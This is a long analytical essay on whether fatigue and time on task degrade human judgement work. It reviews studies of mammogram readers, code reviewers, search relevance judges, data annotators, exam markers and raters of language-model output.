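Individual readers recommended recalling 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the 40th case. Differences between the women seen early and late in a batch accounted for part of this decline. Adjusting for age and earlier screening reduced the fall in the odds of recall from 17% to 11%.

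### Two hundred mammograms in a row

A batch of 35 or 40 cases may be too short to tire an experienced reader, but many readers open the next batch as soon as they finish one. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues used the trial's time stamps to join such batches into longer sessions. They treated 20 minutes or more without a decision as a break and followed readers for up to 200 cases, which takes most of them more than two hours. They also had data on cancers diagnosed in the three years after screening, so they could estimate hit rates as well as the number of cancers found.

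The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and the same 360 readers. The table shows the fitted averages. The averages for recalls and cancers are adjusted for the women's ages and whether they had attended screening before.

| Cases since the last break | Women the reader would recall | Cancers detected per 1,000 women (95% interval) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 7.1 (6.8 to 7.4) | 73.7 seconds |
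| 20 | 4.24% | 7.0 (6.7 to 7.3) | 64.4 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 6.8 (6.4 to 7.2) | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 6.4 (5.8 to 7.2) | 55.1 seconds |

By the 200th case, readers worked about a quarter faster and recalled nearly a third fewer women. The hit rate showed no statistically reliable change. Their criterion rose, and d′ stayed about the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that overall accuracy improved with time on task, and that screening programmes should let readers work through up to 200 cases if they wish.

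Further checks ruled out several other explanations for the drop in recalls. The drop appeared whether readers worked through a batch forwards or backwards, so the order of the women's mammograms could not have caused it. It also appeared in sessions of every length, so it did not come from mixing fast readers who work for hours with cautious ones who stop early. Leaving out cases that readers had put aside for later made no difference.

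The evidence on cancer detection is less settled, but readers may detect modestly fewer cancers late in a session. The best estimate is that the number detected falls by about 9% over 200 cases, though the data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If a gap of only ten minutes counts as a break, the estimate becomes a slight rise.

How much that matters depends on how many avoided false alarms are worth one missed cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that in a programme screening two million women a year, recalling 3.24% of them instead of 4.66% would mean 28,400 fewer recalls. On the same arithmetic, the fitted decline in detection would mean that readers missed about 1,300 more cancers, though a second reader would catch some of them. About one in 20 of the women no longer recalled would then have had cancer, compared with about one in seven of all women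 recalled at the start of a session. Readers were apparently dropping the least suspicious cases, as they would if they were applying a stricter criterion.

### What breaks did to the readers' criterion

The clearest effect of a break was that these readers recalled more women, though a break should also have helped them find more cancers if they had been running out of attention. At the start of a working day, after at least eight hours away, readers recalled about 5% of women, and the rate fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. When the researchers counted every gap of 20 minutes or more as a break, the rate started at 4.7% and fell to 3.2%.

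False alarms followed the same pattern. Readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of women without cancer over the first 30 cases of the day, and 4.3% over the first 30 cases after any break of at least 20 minutes. They also set a lower criterion after more than 12 hours away than after less than an hour. A short break therefore seems to undo less of the shift towards caution than a night away does.

It is unclear why the criterion would reset. These readers examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so they are no longer learning how rare targets are. A long run of normal images may still influence the next decision. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues borrow a model from research on rare targets, in which people both demand more evidence and stop searching sooner. This model fits the faster reading and fewer recalls, but the data cannot confirm that it explains them.

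### Norway and a moving criterion

A Norwegian study seems at first to contradict the English one. Backmann and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 148 radiologists who had read mammograms from 610,104 women, and counted a gap of 15 minutes as a break. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, over the first 100 cases cancers detected fell by 5%, or 0.2 per thousand women, and false recalls fell by 19%, or 10 per thousand. The Norwegian team had no data on missed cancers, so it could not calculate a hit rate.

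The two sets of results are closer than they sound. The English estimate for the first 100 cases is also a fall of about 5% in cancers detected, but only the Norwegian fall was statistically reliable.

A shift in readers' criterion can account for both programmes' results without any decline in their ability to recognise cancer. In England, false recalls fell from about 4.0% to 3.0% of women over the first 100 cases. If a reader starts with a hit rate of 80% and d′ does not change, a criterion shift large enough to produce that fall would lower the hit rate to about 76%, so the reader would detect 4% or 5% fewer cancers. The Norwegian figures imply that false recalls fell from about 5.3% to 4.3%, and the same calculation predicts about 4% fewer cancers detected.

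Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour a shift in the criterion as the explanation, and suggest that it reduced cancer detection more in Norway than in England because the two programmes balance hits against false alarms differently. They caution that the women's risk of cancer and the intervals between screenings differ too. Faster reading may also have contributed in Norway, where radiologists spent less time on each case than English readers. It accounted for an estimated 17% of the fall in cancers detected. The fall could also have simpler causes, such as radiologists putting difficult cases aside or reading higher-risk women's mammograms first.

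### How far the findings carry over

Such field evidence is scarce. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline but knew of only four that had tested for it in real work, overlooking the one by Meuter and Lacherez. Two of the four concerned radar. Wartime operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes, but Pigeau and colleagues found no decline in 1995 among 16 air defence operators who had to spot simulated aircraft in live traffic. The mammography team expects its own findings to apply mainly to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology. Cervical screening would be an obvious place to test them, because NHS guidance there has called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

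Readers in the English data could take a break when they felt tired, so the later cases come disproportionately from people who felt able to continue. This supports letting willing readers carry on, but it does not show that an employer could safely require everyone to read 200 cases. Self-selection was less of a problem in the airport field study, where screeners ended only 129 of 1,170 longer sessions for reasons of their own. The best evidence on people who had no breaks comes from the 2020 simulation, in which participants kept up their performance for an hour but felt more distressed.

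All of these people also knew the work well. English mammogram readers need accreditation, take a test set every year and review the cancers that their centre missed. A newly hired annotator may have done none of this. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because the screeners who lost accuracy in busy lanes were professionals too.

Real stakes may also help, since a radiologist knows that a missed cancer could be fatal, while a laboratory volunteer's mistakes have no such consequences. Earlier research has found that radiologists perform differently in experiments than in the clinic. But the screeners in the 2020 simulation performed steadily even though no aircraft was at risk, so high stakes do not seem necessary, at least for an hour.

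How to judge a stricter criterion depends mostly on how rare targets are. Over the first 100 English cases, the hit rate falls from 80% to 76% and the false alarm rate from 4.0% to 3.0%. Among 1,000 women, nine of whom have cancer, this shift avoids about ten false alarms and misses on average less than half an additional cancer, so total errors fall. Among 1,000 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, the same shift would avoid about five false alarms but miss about 20 more harmful answers, so total errors would rise.

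## Code review: what supports the 60 to 90 minute limit

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's changes to a program before they become part of it. Reviewers are often advised to read 200 to 400 lines at a time, go no faster than about 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

SmartBear, which sells review software, gives versions of all three limits in its *Best Practices for Code Review*. It attributes the limit on size to a study of programmers at Cisco Systems and the limit on speed to its own research. It cites no study for the time limit, which comes mainly from a calculation using the other two numbers and an experiment with 41 students in Glasgow.

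### What the Cisco study measured

In the Cisco study, which ran for ten months and ended in May 2006, about 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing software. SmartBear's tool recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects logged. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's account of the project on AgileConnection, gives totals of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. SmartBear also analysed the data, and it had a commercial interest in the results because the study used its tool.

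Because the defect log was too unreliable to use, the analysts picked 300 reviews at random, read the discussions and counted the defects by hand, according to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a reader's summary of SmartBear's full write-up. They defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of the reviews found none.

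(SmartBear's article says that the 300 were all reviews in which the author had annotated the code beforehand. That cannot be true of the sample behind these figures, because annotated reviews never exceeded 30 defects per thousand lines, and the sample averaged 32.)

SmartBear judged how well a review had worked by its defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. It was also lower in fast reviews, and above 450 lines an hour it was below average 87% of the time. But most reviews were below average whatever their speed, because 61% found no defects and so were below average by definition. This makes the 87% figure weaker evidence against fast reviews than it first appears.

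Defect density is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance because a low value can mean either a careless review or clean code. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, called it inaccurate for this reason. In large or fast reviews, SmartBear took low density to mean that reviewers were missing defects, but in annotated reviews it took low density to mean that the code's authors had already fixed them. It checked the second interpretation by reading the discussions, where it found reviewers arguing with the annotations, but it describes no similar check of the first.

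Another problem is that review speed and defect density are both calculated from the number of lines reviewed. Suppose every review takes half an hour and finds one defect. A 100-line review then has a speed of 200 lines an hour and a density of 10 defects per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line review has a speed of 2,000 lines an hour and a density of 1. Density would therefore fall as size and speed increased. That would be a sign of hasty reviewing if the longer change contained ten times as many defects, but not if most of its extra lines were routine renaming. Speed can also depend on what the reviewer finds, since writing up and discussing a defect takes time.

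Some limit on speed is still sensible, because at 1,000 lines an hour a reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each line. Older guidance for formal inspections was much stricter than SmartBear's. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, quotes limits of about 90 lines an hour from Gilb and Graham, 125 statements from Fagan, and 200 lines from Weller, who had data on more than 400 inspections.

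### How an hour became the limit

SmartBear's analysis used only the total time spent on each review, so it could not show when reviewers' performance began to fall. AgileConnection's article instead derives a one-hour limit from the other two limits, which are 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour.

The 60 to 90 minute limit does not follow from the limits on review size and reading speed. At a maximum of 400 lines an hour, 400 lines take at least an hour, but someone who reads them at 200 lines an hour obeys both rules and takes two hours. The result also depends on which of SmartBear's recommended numbers are used. Reading 400 lines at 300 an hour takes 80 minutes, while reading 200 lines at 500 an hour takes 24.

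The Cisco study is weak evidence either for or against a time limit, because three of its findings are inconsistent. Defect density reportedly fell as reviews got larger, while reading speed and defects found per hour stayed about the same. The steady hourly rate seems to count against fatigue, since larger reviews would have taken longer. But defects per hour equal defects per line multiplied by lines per hour, so if density falls and speed stays the same, the hourly rate should fall too. At least one of the three findings can be only roughly true.

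SmartBear's article also appeals to other studies. Jason Cohen, who wrote the company's book on code review, identified one of them in a chapter of Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010). His graph shows people finding about one defect every ten minutes for an hour, after which their ability to find more "drops off precipitously". The data came from Dunsmore, Roper and Wood's conference paper *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (2000), and Dunsmore's thesis describes the experiment in full.

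### Forty-one students and ten defects

The participants were third-year computer science students at the University of Strathclyde. They had just spent six weeks writing a library system in Java and had done one practice code inspection. Each student worked alone under exam conditions on about 200 lines of new code containing ten defects. They had no checklist and could take up to two hours. They wrote down the time whenever they found a defect.

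The students were in two groups, which received the same code with mostly different defects. The 18 students in one group found 6.3 defects on average and finished in 77 minutes. The 23 in the other group found 6.7 and finished in 80 minutes. After the first hour, the students found only half a defect more on average.

Dunsmore was studying which defects are hard to find, not fatigue. No group rested partway through or started on fresh code after an hour, and the analysis left out false alarms. The results therefore cannot show whether the students' ability to tell defects from correct code changed, or how readily they reported a defect.

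The curve flattened partly because students stopped working. They could have continued for two hours but left after less than 80 minutes on average, and the curve averages over everyone, including those who had already left. The students who stayed longer also tended to find fewer defects. The nine who found eight or nine defects took 71 minutes on average, while the seven who found four or fewer took 89.

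Early finishing cannot be the whole explanation, though. On average, the students worked for at least 17 to 20 minutes beyond the first hour. At their earlier pace, they would have found almost two more defects in that time, but they found an average of only half a defect.

### Running out of defects

Even a reviewer who never tires will find defects more slowly over time, because each defect found leaves one fewer to find. Suppose a piece of code has ten defects, and the reviewer has a 2% chance per minute of noticing each remaining one. After *t* minutes, the expected number found is 10 × (1 − 0.98^*t*).

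| Half-hour | Defects left at the start | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 3.0 | 1.4 |

This reviewer's attention does not drop, but they find less than a third as many defects in the third half-hour as in the first, a decline that would look much like fatigue on a graph.

Real defects also differ in difficulty, so reviewers find the easy ones first and the rate of discovery falls more sharply. In Dunsmore's first group, all 18 students found two of the defects. Nobody in either group found the subtlest one, which involved deleting items from a list while stepping through it.

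The share of students who found each defect can be used to estimate roughly how much they would slow down without fatigue. The estimate gives each defect its own constant chance of discovery per minute, set to match the share of students who had found it by the average finishing time. Students who didn't tire would then find about 0.5 defects after the first hour in one group and 0.8 in the other, or 0.7 overall. The actual overall figure was 0.5. This calculation is crude, partly because it assumes that everyone stopped at the same time, but it suggests that fatigue explains little of the slowdown.

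Dunsmore's third experiment also counts against a general one-hour limit. In it, 69 students had 90 minutes to find 14 defects, each using one of three methods. Those who worked through a checklist of common faults found 7.3 on average, and their progress slowed sharply after an hour. Those who traced how the program would handle particular tasks found 5.7 and showed no similar slowdown. If an hour of concentration were enough to tire reviewers, both groups should have slowed.

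Dunsmore suggests the checklist group may have slowed because its members finished sooner, after an average of 72 minutes compared with 82. They also had fewer defects left to find. With only 23 students using each method, the comparison cannot rule out some fatigue in either group.

To separate fatigue from a shortage of defects, an experiment has to give people fresh code late in the session. Researchers could have each person review three pieces of code with known defects for half an hour each, in random order, balanced so that each piece comes first, second and third equally often. If people found fewer defects in whichever piece came third, a shortage of defects could not explain it. A second group could rest before the third piece, to test whether a break helps. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, to check whether people had become stricter about what they report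 as a defect. Studies of labelling can vary the order of items in the same way.

Records from real projects are similarly ambiguous. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* limits planned inspection meetings to two hours. But Shull and Seaman (2008) analysed inspections of software documents and code across the agency in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, and the 36 inspections with more than two hours of meetings found 23.6 defects on average, compared with 7.1 in the 644 shorter ones.

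The long inspections also found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. A tired team would find fewer per hour, but so would an alert team that had already found the obvious problems. Teams may also have kept going because they kept finding defects. Some of the long inspections were probably several short meetings added together, with rest in between.

What a reviewer should do after an hour depends on why they are finding fewer defects. A tired reviewer needs a break, but one who has found everything they are likely to notice could start on different code at once, while a colleague might do better with the original code. Inspectors in Porter and colleagues' experiment at Lucent Technologies often found completely different defects in the same code. That suggests a second reader could help, although larger teams in that experiment did not reliably find more defects.

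### The last file in the list

Code changes often involve several files. Review tools usually list them alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. If attention fades during a review, reviewers should be most likely to miss defects in the last file.

In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues began by looking for this pattern in 219,476 sets of proposed changes to 138 Java projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Files lower in the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests.

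*Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that the number of comments only roughly measures review quality, and uses later bug fixes instead. Reviewers may also ignore the alphabetical order of files. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looks for signs that they follow other orders, such as starting with the file with the largest change.

Fregnan and colleagues then ran an experiment that moved the same defects between the first and last files. They recruited 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five files of 44 to 63 lines each. One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at the lowest qualifying level. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program overcharge for shipping to one country. About half the participants got the discount defect in the first file and the shipping defect in the last, and the rest got the reverse.

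| Defect | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Reviewers' odds of finding the discount defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file than when it was in the first. The difference for the missing "break" was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the two effects were not reliably different, so the experiment does not show that position matters for only one kind of defect.

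The difference appeared well within an hour. On average, the first file was visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. If the times for the other three files fell between those two, the whole review averaged at most about 40 minutes.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention may have faded, or that the earlier files had filled people's working memory. A simpler explanation is that people spent less time on the last file. Across both defects, participants found 57% in the first file and 40% in the last. If every minute of viewing gave the same chance of noticing a defect, the shorter time alone would have cut the figure from 57% to about 45%. Most of the drop may therefore have come from the shorter time rather than from poorer attention while reading. Reviewers still miss defects in that case, but they could address this by starting with the riskiest file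 or going back to the last one.

Few participants noticed this effect in themselves. About three-quarters said a defect's position had not affected whether they found it. Reviewers may therefore be poor judges of when they have started to skim.

Eye-tracking studies suggest some reasons why code review is demanding. Fregnan and colleagues cite work by Busjahn and colleagues, who found that people jump around more when reading code than when reading ordinary text. Abid and colleagues found that programmers spend the most time on the places where one part of a program calls another. In an experiment without eye tracking, Baum and colleagues found that reviewers with greater working memory were better at finding defects that depended on several parts of the code. Dunsmore's students also tended to miss defects of this kind. None of these studies establishes how a reviewer's mental load changes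 over an hour or two.

### Large changes from coding agents

The limits on size and speed are harder to follow when an AI coding agent writes the changes, because an agent can produce thousands of lines in the time a person needs to review a few hundred. At 400 lines an hour, 5,000 lines would take twelve and a half hours to read. A team that cannot spare the time has to read faster, leave some code unread, or rely more on automated tests. The Cisco figures suggest that reviewers miss more defects when they read faster, but the figures come from code that people wrote, and an agent may make different mistakes.

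Dunsmore's curve is an even less certain guide to reviewing an agent's output. The students slowed down largely because they had only 200 lines and ten defects. Someone reviewing an agent's output may have new code to read all day, so a shortage of defects would not slow them in the same way. If their hit rate fell on new code of similar difficulty, that would be much better evidence that time on task affects performance than anything in the Cisco or Strathclyde data.

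## Labelling, relevance judging and exam marking over a work session

Annotators and examiners must judge every new item, so unlike Dunsmore's students, they don't run out of things to find. But most of these items have no agreed right answer. Researchers can easily measure whether scores rise, people speed up or agreement falls, but none of these changes proves that the judgements got worse.

### Search judges at Bing

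Microsoft employs people to rate web pages as results for queries on its search engine, Bing. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed several hundred thousand of these ratings. The judges chose from five labels (bad, fair, good, excellent and perfect), which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100 in steps of 25.

The judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors kept checking their scores. Bing paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry. Thomas and colleagues expected less closely supervised workers to show larger effects.

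A session ended when a judge paused for more than an hour, though other limits, from 30 minutes to several hours, made little difference. Within a session, scores rose by 1.09 points an hour. The gap between successive scores shrank by 0.016 points per label, and each label took 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

A rise of 1.09 points is equivalent to moving about one page in 23 up one step on the rating scale, for example from good to excellent. That is small compared with the differences between judges, whose average scores differed by up to 13 points even among the middle half. But two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so a drift of this size can matter when Bing compares them.

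Thomas and colleagues think the judges were getting tired. Judges are supposed to consider several qualities besides whether a page is on topic, such as the expertise behind it, and a tired judge may find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check. The researchers also concede that the rating screen may have made good scores easier to click.

The session analysis had no correct scores to compare with, so it shows that scores drifted over a session but not whether they became less accurate. If judges were too harsh at the start, a rise of one point an hour would have made them more accurate.

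The log is also an imperfect record of rest. A judge could stop for 50 minutes without ending the session. More than half of the judges used at least two of the platform's applications in any twelve-minute window, so a gap in one application's log may be time spent labelling something else.

### The hour of the day and the first label

Time of day affected scores more than time in the session. Depending on the judge's local hour, average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean, between 2 and 6 a.m., to 2.71 points above it, in the morning and early afternoon. This 6.5-point range is about six times the hourly drift. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for each judge's usual scoring level, so it was not just due to different people working at different hours.

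Scores also vary by time of day, which complicates the fatigue explanation. Someone who starts work early in the morning moves into hours when scores are higher anyway, and Thomas and colleagues do not report adjusting the 1.09-point figure for this. When they examined time of day and time in the session together, scores rose most steeply during sessions near the start and end of the working day, but fell during overnight sessions. If tired judges simply gave higher scores, scores should have risen overnight too. Thomas and colleagues suggest that fatigue combines with other influences, and mention daily changes in mood as one possible reason for the differences between hours.

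Larger disruptions can come from outside the work. In April 2021, one of Bing's daily measures, which normally moved by about 0.1 points, dropped by almost 1.5. The drop came mainly from judges in a few countries, and in most of those countries many people were observing a religious festival that had just begun. Relabelling the same material returned the score to normal. Nobody interviewed the judges, so the festival is only a plausible explanation.

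The first label in a session also influenced the next few. Across more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges, judges who began a session with "bad" were 9% more likely than usual to use "bad" again later, and 14% less likely to use "perfect". Those who began with "perfect" were 47% more likely to use it again. The pattern held for every label except "fair". Since pages arrived in random order, the quality of the first page should have been unrelated to the quality of the rest.

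The first label's influence on later ones faded gradually and was gone soon after the tenth. Thomas and colleagues suggest that judges make a reasonable guess about the first page, then adjust until they have seen enough pages to settle on a scale. But every label may influence the ones after it, which would also make the second label resemble the first most closely and later labels resemble it less. Carterette and Soboroff found that other relevance judges who had just marked a document as relevant were 22% more likely to give the next one the same label.

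Early items can also push scores the other way. In an experiment by Scholer and colleagues, judges who first saw 20 high-quality documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than judges who had started with poor ones. In either case, someone who compares the opening minutes of a session with the rest may mistake this settling-in for fatigue.

Familiarity also raised scores, by about half a point each time a judge saw a page from the same website. Familiarity had almost no correlation with time in the session, so it probably doesn't explain the hourly drift.

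### Faster can mean better practised

The shorter time per label is weak evidence that Bing's judges were tired. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) recorded almost the same change among people marking errors in English-to-German machine translations. With each passage, these raters sped up by 0.17 seconds using one marking method and 0.20 seconds using another. Kocmi and colleagues attributed this to learning, whereas Thomas and colleagues favoured fatigue as the explanation for Bing's judges because those judges' scores were also becoming more alike.

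A rough calculation suggests that the speed-up at Bing could not have continued for long. Scores rose by 1.09 points an hour and by 0.013 points per label, which implies about 84 labels an hour, or one every 43 seconds including pauses. If each label took 0.16 seconds less than the last, the time per label would reach zero after a little more than three hours. Judges must have gained most of their speed early and then levelled off, as people usually do with practice. Fatigue may still have contributed later.

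People can speed up a great deal before they have had time to tire. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, people saw 15 pairs of posts and chose which post in each pair a moderator should review first. They took an average of 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the last. The whole task took less than six minutes.

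Agreement between annotators is a useful second check. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques, and labelled some of the material both before and after the main work. They were much faster the second time but no less consistent with one another. Their agreement, which was not very good to begin with, went from 0.319 to 0.327 on Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), a difference that could easily be chance. Annotators with relevant expertise improved slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, and the others stayed about the same.

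### Stable over months

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, kept up their accuracy for months in a study of about nine million annotations (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016, *A Glimpse Far into the Future*). Some workers described parts of photographs, some wrote questions and answers about the photographs, and others checked those questions and answers. The researchers focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five hours or more.

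| Work | Period | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 9 months | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 3 months | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 3 months | 88.1% | 89.0% |

An answer counted as accurate if it matched the majority vote of other workers. That was a good standard here, because the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2% of it. The people checking answers also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per check to less than 3.4, with no loss of accuracy.

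Their writing did become more repetitive. The share of two-word phrases that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions. About 7% of the people describing images ended up writing generic phrases that would fit almost any picture. Because such phrases are true, an accuracy check can completely miss the increase in repetition.

These results do not contradict the Bing study, because the two measure changes over different periods. Hata and colleagues put each worker's whole career on a scale from 0% to 100%, so a single point on their graphs mixes the beginnings and ends of many sittings. If a worker's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% every day and recovered overnight, the graph would show a steady 85% for months. The Bing analysis can detect a change over an afternoon, but it does not establish whether judges become worse after half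 a year in the job.

Mechanical Turk workers can also stop whenever they like, and the least accurate may stop first. Hata and colleagues tested this with 1,134 new workers, whose accuracy they measured with three gold items in every 58 questions. Each worker needed a rating of either 96% or 70% to have their work accepted, and only some could see their rating. The stricter standard mainly changed who kept working. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% in all four groups, but of the 267 workers who needed 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped once it fell below that level.

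### A turning point after an hour and a half

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied continuous work more directly in *Minority Reports*. On a professional platform, 94 annotators answered simple questions about objects cut out of street photographs, such as whether an object was a human being. They gave more than a million answers in six days, averaging 0.9 seconds each. Several people answered each question, and the platform took the majority answer as correct. The researchers ended a session whenever one answer took more than ten minutes.

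Annotators disagreed with the majority less often as a session went on, then more often again. In the researchers' fullest model, which accounts for image difficulty and differences between workers, the odds of disagreeing fell by 39% over about the first 1.6 hours, then rose back to their starting level by about 3.2 hours. If this curve is right, a half-hour limit would have stopped these annotators while they were still improving.

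The exact turning point deserves little weight, though. Liao and colleagues fitted a parabola, which always has a turning point and must rise as steeply as it fell. Their model also assumes that a worker's successive answers are independent after accounting for the worker and the image, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are. When 18 annotators answered about 176,000 similar questions over two days, the same full model showed no reliable change with time.

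### Falling agreement on tweets

Three students at a South African university labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, and their agreement fell over about ten weeks (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*). After some practice, the students worked through seven batches of 500 tweets, marking each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth.

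This version of kappa assumes that chance would spread the answers evenly over the five labels, so it does not fall just because one label becomes rarer, as ordinary kappa can. Any two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and about 68% in the last.

Abdulmumin and colleagues considered whether the students had begun to label tweets without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during practice to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two of the three students.

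A change in the mix of tweets could account for much of the increase in run length, so longer runs of the same label do not necessarily mean that annotators were thinking less. Across the finished dataset, about 15% of the tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If an attentive person labelled tweets in that proportion and in random order, the average run would be 1.6 labels long. The average would be 1.5 with equal numbers of all three, and about 1.8 in a batch with 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral.

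Speed did not predict agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in practice to less than nine by the sixth batch, but most of that speedup came early, while kappa was still high. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they all labelled the same way. This second comparison could hide any harm from rushing, because ambiguous tweets probably take longer and also cause more disagreement.

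The best predictor that Abdulmumin and colleagues found was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy and a similar view of borderline cases. They recommend giving everyone a short window, such as 48 hours, to finish each batch.

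But labels made close together in time tended to come from early in the project. In the first two batches, the average gap between the first and last label was less than a day, and in the seventh it was more than 20 days. The researchers do not split the four groups by batch, so the table may partly compare early tweets with late ones. The early batches could have had higher agreement because the students remembered their training, had more energy, or were not yet preparing for tests. Deadlines piled up around the fifth batch, and the seventh ran towards the end of the semester. Busy students might both spread out their work and take less care over it.

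Being early cannot fully explain the kappa of 0.98, which is higher than the 0.92 for the first batch as a whole. The students may have worked side by side. Two people who start together will be a minute apart after 60 tweets if one takes a second longer on each. To stay within a minute of each other on 901 tweets, three people would have had to keep pace with one another or repeatedly restart together. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked. If they discussed their labels, the high kappa is not a sign of better judgement.

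The middle of the table also fits poorly with the idea that shared energy matters. Tweets that students labelled within an hour of each other had the same kappa as those labelled up to a day apart, when the students' energy could have been quite different. The first group had only 120 tweets, though, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Comparing simultaneous and separate labels within the same batch would be a fairer test. The project shows that agreement can collapse over a few weeks, but not that labelling at the same time would have prevented it.

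### Fewer positive labels, or more

Annotators looking for something undesirable may report it less often as they go on. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarises an experiment in which people became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive the more statements they had already labelled. The change was statistically reliable but small.

It resembles the fall in recalls among mammogram readers. Annotators might likewise have demanded more evidence as they went on, but they might also have become used to abusive language or learned to choose the answer that caused them the least trouble. Without correct labels, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. In an earlier part of the same project, Beck and colleagues found that labels also depended on whether people answered the two classification questions on one screen or two.

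*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found a change in the opposite direction, which occurred between days. Two annotators judged whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying. The researchers shuffled the examples and secretly repeated 80 of them for each person. One annotator called 5.6% of a group of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The other annotator's rate was flat after the first fifth of the work.

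When labelling the repeated items, one annotator gave the same label as before on 61 of 80 and the other on 67. So even people whose overall rate is steady may change their minds on one item in five. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the annotators labelled the second, so they considered whether knowing the early results had influenced the later labels. The main results did not change in a way that suggested this.

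### Exam marking with known scores

Exam boards often have a better standard than majority vote, because senior examiners can agree on a score in advance. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, used these "true" scores to compare work schedules for 72 people marking spoken answers in the TOEFL iBT, an English test. The raters marked about 14,000 recordings, of which 5,446 already had a true score.

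Four schedules differed in total marking time per day and in how long raters worked without a break. Marking was accurate overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were, on average, more accurate, consistent and productive. Those who worked six hours in three two-hour sessions were the most accurate and consistent.

This is useful evidence for limiting the working day and dividing it up. It does not support a half-hour limit, since the most successful raters worked for two hours at a time. Because the comparison is between schedules, it also does not show that their accuracy held steady throughout those two hours. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 18 raters, so a few unusually good raters could have affected the ranking.

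### Rating the output of language models

There is little comparable evidence about people who rate answers from language models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain part of the reason. The datasets used to train models on human preferences often include timestamps but usually don't record breaks, workload or time on task. Some also lack reliable rater identifiers, so the timestamps can't be used to separate one person's session from another's.

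In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories written by language models and rated them on six qualities. A typical pair took 5.2 minutes, so each person's full set took about five hours. The researchers checked for fatigue by plotting each person's time per pair in the order they had worked. One unusually fast rater kept a consistent pace, with no sign of rushing.

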